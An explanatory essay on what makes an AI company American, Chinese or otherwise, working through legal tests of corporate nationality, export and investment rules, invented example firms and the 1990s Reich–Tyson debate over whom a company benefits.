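# The corporate nationality of AI firms with global investors, staff and markets

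## What it means to say that an AI company belongs to a country

The corporate nationality of an AI company is the tie between that company and a country. In everyday speech, OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese. All four are frontier AI developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. But a frontier developer may have ties to many countries, through shareholders in the Gulf, researchers in London, data centres in Scandinavia and customers almost everywhere. Which tie determines its nationality depends on the test applied, and different tests can give different countries.

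Lawyers have faced the question of a company's nationality in other industries. Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak (2026) argue in *Corporate National Identity* that no single test now settles the nationality of a large company. They say it depends on a combination of law, economics, politics and public image, and that the weight of each varies with the setting.

An AI company's nationality matters because governments give help and impose restrictions on that basis. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose packages of AI technology for sale abroad (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). An under secretary said that American leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies", although private firms own that AI. According to the news site CyberScoop, American officials will present the chosen products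 to other governments as a "full-stack American AI export package", which covers everything from the chips to the finished application. The companies may also get priority in export licensing and referrals to government lenders. The law firm Pillsbury notes that applicants must submit information on who owns and controls the members of each group, so the programme does not rely on the American label alone.

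Companies encourage this way of speaking when it suits them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the talking points that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, prepared for Senate testimony in 2018. They called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief behind such statements, that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. That belief combines several separate claims. A company could be legally American yet do little for American interests, or serve them well while most of its owners live abroad.

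### The two-team picture

The two-team picture is the view that AI companies form an American side and a Chinese side, which compete on behalf of their states. President Trump relied on it on 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, when he told reporters that the United States would not slow AI development. He also said that he "would rather not integrate" American work with China's and that "we're leading China by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026), though private companies hold that lead.

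Sporting language about AI companies predates the current models. *The Battle for Artificial Intelligence Supremacy* (2019), published by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, divided seven technology companies into an "American team" of four, including Google and Microsoft, and a "Chinese side" of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, even though it argued that the contest was between companies rather than countries.

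The United States and China can each fit the same product into their own story of an AI race. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated the model as having come out of nowhere and put China ahead. Liu and Widder (2026) compare the two reactions in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* and think "who is winning?" is the wrong question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the stronger objection that the race between the two countries has been largely a fiction.

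### Nine things "an American company" can mean

The phrase "an American company" can stand for at least nine different claims, and the same nine apply to any other country.

- The company is registered in the United States: it came into being under American law.
- It is run from there. The senior managers take the main decisions in an American office, wherever the registration papers are.
- Americans own it, in the sense that they hold the shares, or the votes, or both.
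- Its staff are there. This can mean that the researchers work in the United States or that they are American citizens, which are different facts about a workforce.
- Its computing is there: the machines that train and run its models stand on American soil.
- It sells there, and American customers supply most of its revenue.
- It is under American orders. The government in Washington has the legal power to make it act, stop, hand over data or refuse a customer.
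- It is loyal to the United States, so that its leaders would take the American side if the interests of two countries collided.
- It is good for Americans, who get the jobs, taxes, profits, knowledge or security that it produces.

Anyone can settle the first claim in a few minutes by checking a public register. The claim about loyalty is a prediction of how people will act under pressure, and the last claim depends on what one counts as a benefit and for whom. Milhaupt and colleagues describe something close to these two claims when they write that what matters in politics is whose interests people understand a company to serve, and to which polity, "if any", it will be loyal when pressures conflict.

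### A company with several answers

Larkfield AI is an invented developer whose parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. The founder, a Canadian citizen, runs it from San Francisco with a handful of executives. Of its 1,000 staff, 400 work in San Francisco, 350 in London and 250 in Bengaluru. Two thirds of its computing power is in Norway and the rest in Texas. American customers bring in 30% of revenue, European customers 45% and Asian customers 25%. The founder holds 15% of the shares, an Emirati state investment fund 20%, pension funds in Europe and Asia 35% and American venture capital funds 30%.

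Larkfield is American by some measures but not by others. Its management is American and based in San Francisco, but the company is registered in the Cayman Islands, most of its machines are in Norway and its largest market is Europe. The United States has 40% of the staff, more than any other country. The US government can give orders to the managers, and the Norwegian government can give orders to whoever operates the data centre in Norway. The founder often says that the company stands with the world's democracies, but that does not commit it to any particular country. Americans benefit from their share of the jobs and perhaps 30% of any dividends, while the data centre uses a large amount of a Norwegian town's electricity.

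Measuring how much of a company's business is abroad cannot settle its nationality, because someone must first decide which country is home. The United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, publishes a transnationality index for large multinationals, which Milhaupt and colleagues describe. The index averages the foreign shares of a company's assets, sales and employees. If Larkfield's home is the United States, and 65% of its assets, 70% of its sales and 60% of its staff are elsewhere, its score is (65 + 70 + 60) / 3 = 65. That is well below the score of firms such as Nestlé, which have at times had more than 90% of their assets, sales and employment abroad. If Larkfield's home is instead the Cayman Islands, where it has only a registered address, its score is 100.

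### Parents, shares and votes

A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, and it can hold shares in other companies. A company that controls another is its parent, and the company it controls is a subsidiary. Larkfield's Cayman company is the parent of a Delaware subsidiary that employs the San Francisco staff, a British subsidiary that employs the London staff, and others. Each subsidiary has its own registration, so one group can contain companies of several nationalities. *Key Definitions*, a Boston College guide to American export law, gives a working definition of a "U.S. person" that includes any entity incorporated in the United States. A foreign person is any person or company outside that definition, though the exact wording varies between sets of regulations. Under the working definition, Larkfield's Delaware subsidiary is American and its Cayman parent is foreign.

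Corporate groups often have several layers, in which a subsidiary has subsidiaries of its own. The ultimate parent is the company at the top, which no other company controls. Officials who suspect that a local subsidiary is a front will look for the ultimate parent.

A share usually carries both an economic stake, which is a claim on the company's profits and value, and a vote on who sits on its board. A company can separate the two by issuing shares with different numbers of votes. Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes or appoint most of the directors, however small the holder's economic stake. If each of the founder's shares in Larkfield carries ten votes and every other share carries one, her 15 shares in every 100 give her 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. The Emirati fund is entitled to 20% of the profits but has less than 9% of the votes. Under this arrangement, anyone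 whose ten-vote shares make up more than one-eleventh of all shares can outvote the other shareholders combined. Larkfield is therefore Canadian-owned when ownership is judged by votes, but has no single national owner when it is judged by economic stake.

ByteDance, the parent of the video app TikTok, has this kind of structure. Milhaupt and colleagues report that global institutional investors hold 60% of its shares, while its founder, a Chinese citizen, keeps voting control of a parent company in the Cayman Islands.

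The Emirati shareholder in the example is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. Such funds buy stakes in foreign companies much as pension funds do, and many of their holdings give them little or no say in how a company is run. But their owners are governments, which may want things other than a return. The funds' stakes can also be hard to see. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, points out that state money may reach American companies through financial intermediaries, and that private equity firms do not have to disclose who their investors are.

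### Compute and export controls

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer can rent compute in another country and use it over the internet, so the chips, their owner and their user may be in three different places.

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most of the controls that apply to AI chips. For some years these restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is intended to close this gap. In announcing it, BIS (2026) referred to protecting "sensitive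 American technology" and to access to "super intelligence" chips. The term "super intelligence" follows an executive order of September 2026 that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres, wherever in the world they are. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore treated like its parent for this purpose. The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips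 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers that have an American headquarters or an American-headquartered ultimate parent, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. Two data centres in Malaysia could therefore face different rules for identical chips because of where the buyers or their ultimate parents have their headquarters. Larkfield, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and managed from San Francisco, would presumably count as American here, although its parent is a foreign person under the definition in the university guide.

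An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. If the person has had more than one, BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) count the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a Chinese-born engineer has become a Canadian citizen and joins Larkfield in San Francisco on a work visa. If a colleague shows her controlled source code, the company has legally exported it to Canada. Once she becomes an American citizen or permanent resident, the deemed export rules no longer apply to her. The Boston College guide notes that the separate American regulations on military technology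 are stricter and count every country in which a person holds or has ever held citizenship.

Rostoum observes that export law may also forbid a company to share controlled technology with a foreign investor, even when the government has approved the investment. The Emirati fund could own a fifth of Larkfield and have no right to see Larkfield's most valuable technology.

### Open-weight models

A developer's most valuable product is usually a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which other people can download, run on their own machines and train further.

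An open-weight model can acquire national ties that its developer does not have. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how Taiwan's government spent $7.4 million on a project to build a chatbot model, TAIDE. The engineers started from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on Taiwanese government and media data. One purpose was to give Taiwan an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. Singapore also used Llama for the second version of its SEA-LION model family, and an open model from Google for part of the third.

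## Nationality in law: registration, headquarters and control

Lawyers mainly use three tests to decide which country a company belongs to. Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the country under whose law it was formed. Under the real seat test, it has the nationality of the country where its managers actually run it. Under the control test, it takes the nationality of its owners or of the people who choose its directors. A single country's courts and ministries may use all three tests for different purposes.

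### Place of incorporation

The best-known ruling on incorporation concerns diplomatic protection, a state's right to take up the case of a national whom another state has wronged. Barcelona Traction, Light and Power was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity to Catalonia through subsidiaries. The Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency it needed to pay interest on its sterling bonds, and in February 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt at the request of three bondholders. The trustees in bankruptcy cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain, issued new ones and sold them to a new company, which took over the whole business in Spain. Canada protested for some years and then stopped. Belgium eventually sued Spain, arguing that Belgians owned 88% of Barcelona Traction's shares.

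The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one, without deciding whether Spain had acted unlawfully. It held that the right to protect a company belongs to the state where the company is incorporated and has its registered office. That state was Canada. It was free to drop the matter, and its decision to do so gave Belgium no right to step in.

The judges worried mainly about the consequences of letting the shareholders' states make claims too. They saw no fair way to let the state of a 90% owner sue while turning away the state of a 1% owner, and shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. They also pointed out that investors tend to incorporate abroad for tax or other advantages, and thought it fair for those investors to bear the risks of that choice. Shareholders who wanted more protection would have to get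 it from treaties or contracts with the host state.

The Barcelona Traction judgment does not establish that registration alone is always enough to determine a company's nationality. The International Court of Justice noted that some states protect a company only if its management is also on their territory or their nationals own a substantial part of it, though no such test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. The Court still listed the company's other links with Canada, including its accounts, share registers and many years of board meetings. Judges Petrén and Onyeama added in a declaration that nobody had disputed the company's Canadian nationality, so the Court had not had to consider whether a company needs a genuine connection. The nationality of a company with only an address in its country of registration could be harder to settle.

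### Headquarters

A company's place of registration is easy to check, but the company can easily choose it. US federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, partly to protect outsiders from local prejudice. For a long time they treated a company as a citizen only of the state where it was incorporated, so a company could do nearly all its business in one state, incorporate in another and gain access to the federal courts at home. In 1958 Congress made each company a citizen of the state where it has its "principal place of business" as well, and judges disagreed for the next half-century about what that phrase meant.

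In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a company's principal place of business is the "nerve center" from which its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities, which is normally its headquarters. Two Californians had sued the car rental company Hertz over wages in a California court, and Hertz wanted to move the case to a federal one. California had 273 of Hertz's 1,606 rental locations and brought in $811 million of its $4.37 billion in revenue, less than a fifth of each total. The lower courts nevertheless called Hertz a Californian company because it did significantly more business there than in any other state. The Supreme Court rejected this method. Hertz's evidence suggested that its nerve center was in New Jersey, but the Court sent the case back so that the employees could contest that.

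One objection to measuring business activity was that it would make almost every national retailer Californian, because so many people live in California. Another was the cost of arguing over how to weigh staff against sales or buildings. The nerve centre test also has odd results. A company whose shops and workers are all in New Jersey is a New York company if its officers work in New York, and the Court accepted this for the sake of a clear rule. It would not accept a mail drop as a nerve centre, or an office that directors visit only for board meetings. For companies whose officers work in several places and coordinate over the internet, it told judges only to look for the overall centre of direction.

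*Hertz* was about American states, but governments use headquarters to sort companies by country too, as in the American rule on rented chips.

### Control

Trading with the enemy was a crime in Britain during the First World War, and British judges had to decide whether a company registered in London could be an enemy. The Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain) sold German tyres in Britain. The tyres' German manufacturer held 23,398 of the company's 25,000 shares, and other Germans held all the rest except one, which belonged to the company secretary, a German by birth who had become a British subject in 1910. All the directors were German. In October 1914 the company sued Daimler for about £5,600 for goods supplied before the war, and Daimler replied that paying would be trading with the enemy.

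The Court of Appeal sided with the tyre company, which it considered English. Soon afterwards, Sir J. D. Rees complained in the Commons that "technical compliance" gave a practically foreign company advantages that should go to British ones (Hansard, 1915).

The House of Lords, in *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916), reversed the decision. All the judges agreed that the secretary had no authority to start the lawsuit, which was enough to end it. Lord Parker admitted that he did not strictly need to go further, but with the agreement of three colleagues he set out the control test that made the case famous. A company registered in Britain and run by agents who live there is presumed to be a friend. It becomes an enemy if the people who actually control it live in an enemy country, or if they follow the enemy's instructions, wherever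 they live. Enemy shareholders cannot by themselves make a company an enemy, in part because no court could say what fraction would be too many, but their holdings are evidence of who may be giving the orders.

Lord Parker found only that control of the tyre company needed close investigation, not that the company was an enemy. Lord Parmoor thought there was nothing to investigate. He had a serious point about how much control was left, because the war had suspended the powers of the German directors and shareholders, any employee in England who dealt with them risked prosecution, and the secretary denied any contact with them. Lord Parker answered that people who act for a company have an interest in satisfying those who can later dismiss them. The ruling was also narrower than some politicians thought. Hansard (1916) records that within days a minister told the Commons that it did not necessarily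 affect every business then under supervision.

### Owners and directors in a trade agreement

Trade treaties set out ownership and control in more exact terms. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), members of the World Trade Organization promise certain treatment to each other's service companies and may refuse it to companies from elsewhere, so they need a rule for deciding which member a company belongs to. Article XXVIII, in the text UNCTAD publishes, gives two tests. A company belongs to a member if it is organized under that member's law and does substantial business there or in any other member. If it supplies its service by setting up in the customer's country, for example through a local subsidiary, it belongs to a member if that member's people or companies own or control it.

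Under the article, people of a member own a company if they beneficially own more than 50% of its equity, meaning that they get the benefit of the shares, whoever's name is on the register. They control it if they can name a majority of its directors or otherwise legally direct what it does. Because the treaty says "owned or controlled", a company with owners from one country and directors chosen by people from another can meet the definition for both countries.

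### Foreign persons and minority stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can start by asking whether an investor is foreign, which is a simpler question than the trade negotiators' because an investor can be foreign without belonging to any particular country. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a foreign person as a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control.

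*31 C.F.R. § 800.220*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a foreign entity as an organisation that exists under foreign law and either has its principal place of business outside the United States or has its shares traded mainly on foreign exchanges. An organisation is exempt if it can show that American nationals ultimately own most of its equity. The law firm Proskauer notes in *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA* that the Treasury adopted a nerve centre test for the principal place of business. The definition thus combines the tests of registration, headquarters and control. As a result, a company that exists under foreign law and operates only abroad is not a foreign person if Americans wholly own and control it. A company registered in the United States but under foreign control is both a foreign person and a "U.S. business".

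A foreign investor can trigger a review without holding a majority. The committee can review any deal that could give a foreign person control, which the regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, defines as the power to decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses it. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, and an investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only the usual protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

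For businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, the threshold is lower still. The committee can review a stake of any size if it comes with a board seat or an observer at board meetings, access to non-public technical information, or a say in certain sensitive decisions. The official text on GovInfo gives the example of a 4% stake in a maker of critical technology, with the right to send an observer to its board. A foreign investor that buys 7% of the same kind of company on the open market, as a purely passive investment, falls outside both rules. The 13% investor in the earlier example would fall under this rule because of its board seat, if the company were in one of the sensitive categories. Investors from countries that the committee has approved can be exempt from this lower threshold, but the committee can still review deals that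 would give them control.

### One company, several nationalities

Thornmere AI is a hypothetical AI developer with its registered office in Singapore. Its senior officers run it from London. A state fund in Abu Dhabi owns 55% of the shares, and the company's American founders, who live in London, own the other 45%. Under an agreement with the fund, the founders name four of the seven directors.

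| Purpose of the test | What decides the answer | Thornmere's nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protection | Place of incorporation and registered office | Singaporean |
| Court jurisdiction, if judges applied *Hertz* to countries | Where senior officers direct the company | British |
| Services trade, judged by ownership | Who owns more than half of the equity | Emirati |
| Services trade, judged by control | Who can name most of the directors | American |
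| Trading with the enemy | Where the people in control live, and whose instructions they follow | Depends on the founders' conduct |
| American investment review | Place of incorporation, headquarters, majority ownership and control | Foreign |

The two rows on services trade apply when Thornmere sets up a subsidiary abroad, say in Japan. The United Arab Emirates could claim the subsidiary through the fund's 55%, and the United States through the founders' power over the board. Singapore could also claim it, since Thornmere is a Singaporean company and owns all of it. Thornmere counts as Singaporean under GATS even if it has no staff in Singapore, because doing business in another member country, as it does in London, is enough.

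The wartime test is the hardest to apply. If Singapore were at war with the United States and its judges followed Lord Parker, they would note that the founders live in London and ask whether the founders were taking instructions from the US government. The founders' American passports would not be decisive.

In an American investment review, Thornmere is a foreign entity even though its founders control the board, because it exists under foreign law, its nerve centre is in London and Americans own less than half of it. The committee could therefore review a deal that gave Thornmere 4% of a Californian maker of critical technology and an observer on that company's board. If the fund sold 6% of Thornmere to the founders, Americans would own 51% and Thornmere would stop being a foreign entity, although its registration, headquarters and board would be unchanged. It would still be a foreign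 person if the fund kept enough power to control it, since more than one party can have control under the committee's rules.

### Whose company is it really?

Lawyers tolerate different tests of nationality because a mistake has different consequences in each setting. A state that has seized a company's property needs to know which government it must answer to, and registration usually identifies just one. A judge choosing between courts needs a quick answer, before the parties spend money arguing about it. In wartime, enemies may hide behind a company, so a test they can pass by filing papers is useless. Because of these differences, the International Court of Justice refused to draw lessons from wartime property laws, and Lord Parker thought the rules for peacetime business were a poor guide to who is an enemy in war.

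An obvious objection is that none of this shows whose company Thornmere *really* is. Lord Halsbury, another of the judges in the *Daimler* case, was impatient with legal form and compared paying the tyre company to handing gold to the enemy and pleading that the bag was made in England. On this view, a company has a true nationality that its paperwork may not show, and the legal tests are more or less clumsy attempts to find it.

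But it is hard to say what that true nationality would consist of. These tests use only facts about where Thornmere is registered, who runs it, who owns it and who picks its directors. To choose a single country, one has to decide how much each fact matters, and that depends on why one is asking. Lord Parker thought that a company has a nationality only by "a figure of speech". Lord Parmoor saw no reason why the word could not properly apply to a company, but he meant nationality based on registration, which is only one of the tests.

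The idea that a nationality must be genuine to count has a weak legal basis even for individuals. It comes from the International Court of Justice's 1955 *Nottebohm* decision, which required a "genuine link" between a person and a state. According to *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'* (2019), that requirement was controversial from the beginning and has never been a general rule of international law.

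There may be no further fact about whose company Thornmere is, and I think the complaint is better understood as one about particular tests. Lord Halsbury was right that registration is a bad way to identify an enemy, but a better wartime test can fix that without settling the tyre company's real nationality. People who ask whose company an AI firm is often want to know something else, such as which government can give it orders or who gains from its success. Those questions have answers, but neither a share register nor a head office address is enough to find them.

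## Nationality as benefit to a country's people: the "Who is us?" debate

Another way to decide an AI developer's nationality is to ask who gains from its success. On this test, a company is American to the extent that it makes Americans better off, whoever owns it and wherever it is registered. Americans argued about the test in the early 1990s, when they were worried about Japanese makers of cars and memory chips. Robert Reich, a political economist who later became President Clinton's labour secretary, started the argument in 1990 with "Who Is Us?", an article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

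### Reich's two corporations

Reich compared two imaginary companies. The economist Laura Tyson, who later chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, describes them in *They Are Not Us* (1991), her reply in the magazine The American Prospect. Corporation A has American headquarters and American owners, but most of its employees are foreigners, and it does most of its complex manufacturing and much of its research abroad. Corporation B has foreign headquarters and mostly foreign owners, but most of its employees and factories, and much of its research, are in the United States. Reich thought Corporation B mattered more to America's economic future and so had the better claim to be "us".

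He was attacking the old assumption that what is good for General Motors is good for the nation, which Tyson associates with Charlie Wilson, the company's head after the Second World War. He argues against it in four steps.

1. A country's economic goal is a higher standard of living for its people. Reich defined American competitiveness as the capacity of Americans to add value to the world economy, and so to live better without going ever deeper into debt.
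2. People get that capacity from their skills and from the work they do. The profits of a company that happens to be American do not give it to them.
3. American-owned companies are losing any special tie to the American economy. They invest wherever they expect the best return, as foreign companies do.
4. Money moves easily between countries and most people do not. A country with a skilled workforce can therefore attract good employers from anywhere.

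Reich concluded that the government should help American workers, whoever employs them, and should not favour a company because Americans own it.

Most of the debate was about the third step, a claim about how companies behave. Some of Reich's evidence for a split between big companies and American workers was weaker than it sounds. In a C-SPAN interview about his book *The Work of Nations*, the host read out Reich's figures showing that America's 500 largest industrial companies had created no net new jobs between 1975 and 1990, and that their share of the civilian labour force had fallen from 17% to less than 10%. But a company can shrink its American workforce without sending the work abroad, for example by buying services from smaller American firms. Reich himself told the host that American corporations were changing their shape.

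### Tyson's reply

Tyson agreed with Reich about the goal and about the value of education, infrastructure and research, but she thought his third step was premature. According to her article, the American parent companies of US multinationals accounted for 78% of the groups' assets, 70% of sales and 74% of employees in 1988. All three shares were higher than in 1977.

The multinationals also seemed to keep their better jobs at home. Manufacturing employees of the American parents earned about 17% more, on average, than those of the foreign affiliates in other developed countries. They earned about 360% more than those of affiliates in developing countries, but this is weaker evidence of a difference in the type of work, since wages of every kind were much lower there.

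Research was even more concentrated in the United States. US multinationals did 8.8% of their research and development abroad in 1982, when they had 26.4% of their assets and 29.4% of their sales there. For all American companies, the overseas share was 8.6% in 1988, slightly lower than in 1980. Tyson acknowledged that overseas research spending had grown by 33% between 1986 and 1988, compared with 6% at home, but from a low level. Only 12% of the thousand largest American companies had a foreign director in 1990, down from 17% in 1982.

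Tyson found virtually no real examples of Corporation B. Foreign companies' American affiliates employed 4.1% of workers outside banking in 1988, and 8.5% of those in manufacturing. On average they resembled American companies in pay, output and research spending per worker, although they imported much more. But they varied widely. Ricoh's copier plant in California did little more than assemble foreign parts, while Honda designed and built cars in North America. Honda had come partly because of American trade policy. Limits on Japanese car exports in the early 1980s had left it with a small quota, which it could get around by building cars in the United States.

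Tyson also argued that two companies with the same jobs and laboratories in the United States might affect the country differently over time. A foreign company might drive out American competitors that would have done more of their research in the United States. It might also leave American buyers dependent on a few suppliers. Her main example was memory chips, where six Japanese companies dominated world supply and also made computers that competed with their customers' products. She cited "compelling evidence" that they had used their control over the supply of chips and the terms of sale against American and European computer makers during the shortage of 1987 and 1988.

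This led her to reverse Reich's ranking in some cases. She suggested that chips Texas Instruments made in Japan might do more for competition than chips Fujitsu made in the United States, so it could make sense to favour the American company's foreign factory. She was firmer on defence, writing that foreign companies might not be interchangeable with American ones even if their American operations looked exactly the same. But she did not want the armed forces to buy only from American companies, because that would cost too much and shut out good foreign technology.

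### Reich's rejoinder

Reich replied in the same issue of The American Prospect, in *Who Do We Think They Are?* He called Tyson's main figures "entirely tautological", because American multinationals are defined as those with most of their assets, sales and staff in the United States. He attributed the rise in the home shares since 1977 to the many purely domestic companies that had cautiously begun to expand abroad, and so entered the statistics with nearly all their business still at home.

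This could happen if, for example, ten multinationals cut the share of their staff at home from 70% to 65%, while ten domestic companies of the same size opened their first foreign offices and kept 95% of their staff at home. The domestic companies would then count as multinationals, so the average home share for multinationals would rise from 70% to 80%, even though no company had become more American.

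That is a good objection to Tyson's trend, but the charge of tautology is weaker against her figures on research. If the companies looked American only because of how statisticians had classified them, their research should have been spread across countries about as widely as their sales, but it was spread far less widely.

Reich had other reasons to distrust national totals. Foreign companies have little incentive to own American taxi firms or hairdressers, so their small share of the whole economy does not show how much they own of the industries in which Americans compete with workers elsewhere. Tyson herself had put the foreign share at about half in consumer electronics and a third in chemicals, and Reich added figures of 70% for tyres and almost half for film and recording. In the first half of 1990, the foreign affiliates of American corporations earned a record 43% of their parents'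 total profits. This figure supports his point that an American company can do well while its American operations do badly, though it does not show that jobs had moved abroad.

Reich said that most of the dangers Tyson described could come from American companies too. American companies had also tried to monopolise industries, and antitrust law could deal with any company that did. Public money for research could go to any company that used the results in the United States. He was scathing about American trade negotiators, who had long pressed Japan to accept Motorola's telephones and pagers, which the company made mostly in Kuala Lumpur. "Money is unpatriotic", he wrote, whereas people belong to particular societies, and governments should represent the people.

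Reich's argument appealed to readers on the right more than he wanted. *First and Second Reich*, a 1991 *Cato Journal* article, described him as a leading advocate of industrial policy who had become a leading advocate of freer markets, except in education and infrastructure. Reich insisted in his rejoinder that he still wanted an active industrial policy. He wanted it to promote workers, whereas he thought Tyson wanted it to promote companies.

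Tyson's position was closer to Reich's than it may appear, because she treated ownership largely as evidence of where a company does its best work. A government that can see where the laboratories and good jobs are does not need that evidence. Ownership is more useful for predicting a company's later choices, such as which of two laboratories it will close or which customers will get a scarce product. Reich proposed attaching conditions to all companies in advance, which works only if the government can foresee those choices and enforce the conditions.

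In December 1992, as Clinton was about to announce Tyson's appointment, she mentioned the debate and he told her that she had been right and Reich wrong. Fourteen years after the original exchange, The American Prospect asked Reich and Tyson for their verdicts. Reich thought he had, if anything, understated the trend. Toyota had become the second-largest car manufacturer in the United States, and 48% of American imports came from American companies' operations abroad. Tyson still held that good American jobs would depend on the competitiveness of American companies for the foreseeable future.

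Reich did admit to one mistake, about politics. He had expected government to invest in workers once companies stopped doing so. Instead, companies that depended less on the productivity of Americans had used their influence to lower taxes, and the public investment never came.

### Do multinationals keep a home country?

Other researchers tested the claim that large companies were becoming stateless. Hu (1992) applied several criteria, including the geographical spread of a company's operations, who owns and controls it, and who works for it. He concluded, in the words of his title, that *Global or Stateless Corporations are National Firms with International Operations*. He was responding to both Reich and Kenichi Ohmae, a Japanese management consultant who also wrote about a borderless economy.

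In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, made the narrower finding that multinationals develop their core technology at home. It also found that American, European and Japanese companies still differed in how they raised money and who supervised their managers. Four people who had worked on that project turned the research into a book in 1998. *The Myth of the Global Corporation* (Doremus, Keller and colleagues) concluded that the policies and values of their home countries still decisively shaped the world's leading multinationals. Two of the four, Louis Pauly and Simon Reich (not Robert Reich), made a similar case in *National Structures and Multinational Corporate Behavior* (2012), writing that durable national institutions still seemed to "shape and channel crucial corporate decisions". The article first appeared in 1997, and 2012 is the date of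 an online copy.

These last three works share authors and a period, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to three independent ones. They support Tyson on research. They are also compatible with much of what Reich reported later, because a company can move its factories and back offices abroad and keep its core technology at home. None of this settles whether the home population benefits, since a company may be thoroughly American in its habits, its finance and the location of its laboratories and still do little for the retail and restaurant workers Reich worried about.

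It is also hard to use this evidence to show that *ownership* matters. The typical American multinational of the 1980s had American headquarters, American managers and mostly American shareholders, so figures for such companies cannot show which of these kept the research at home. Larkfield, the invented AI developer run from San Francisco by a Canadian founder, has mostly foreign shareholders. If companies keep research at home because senior people like to have their best researchers nearby, Larkfield will favour California whoever owns its shares.

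### Wages and shares in an AI company

Reich and Tyson were writing mainly about manufacturers, which employ far more people per dollar of company value than AI developers do. Suppose Larkfield, with its 1,000 staff, is worth $50 billion and pays its 400 employees in San Francisco an average of $500,000 a year. Its American payroll is then $200 million. If the company's value rises by 20% in a year, its shareholders gain $10 billion. The American venture capital funds, which hold 30% of the shares, gain $3 billion, fifteen times the American payroll. The Emirati state fund gains $2 billion from its 20% stake, although Larkfield employs nobody in the Emirates.

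Reich's second step is much harder to accept for a company like this. He could treat profits as secondary because a manufacturer's workers received so much of the benefit in wages. At Larkfield, shareholders receive most of the benefit, so a country whose people have the jobs but not the shares misses most of it.

The $3 billion gain goes to the venture funds and their investors, some of whom may be foreigners. Other Americans share in it only through taxes or through pension funds that have invested. No one can spend the gain until the shares are sold, and their price could fall before then. The Emirati fund's gain is easier to assign to a country, because a state owns the fund and can choose to use the money for its citizens. Reich's remark about unpatriotic money does not fit a sovereign wealth fund very well.

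His worry about politics, however, applies more strongly. A company with 400 American employees needs a well-educated American public less than General Motors did, so it has less reason of its own to support the taxes that pay for schools.

His complaint about Motorola is also relevant to the American AI export programme. If officials help Larkfield win a contract in Asia, some of the resulting work will go to its staff in London and Bengaluru. Americans would gain mainly through profits and taxes, and only a little through jobs. Such help may still be worth an official's time, but the case for it differs from the case for helping to sell American-made cars.

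### Research and skills

Tyson's evidence about research applies to AI firms better than Reich's view that a company's home country doesn't matter. If AI developers behave like the multinationals that OTA studied, they will do most of the work on their best models near headquarters. The surrounding area will then gain experienced researchers, some of whom will leave to start their own companies.

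In Britain, the debate applies to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent. By Reich's reasoning, the British should care about the work that researchers do there and should not mind that the profits go to an American company. By Tyson's, they should ask what the parent would do if it had to choose between London and California. Both concerns are reasonable, and the answer to Tyson's question could change quickly.

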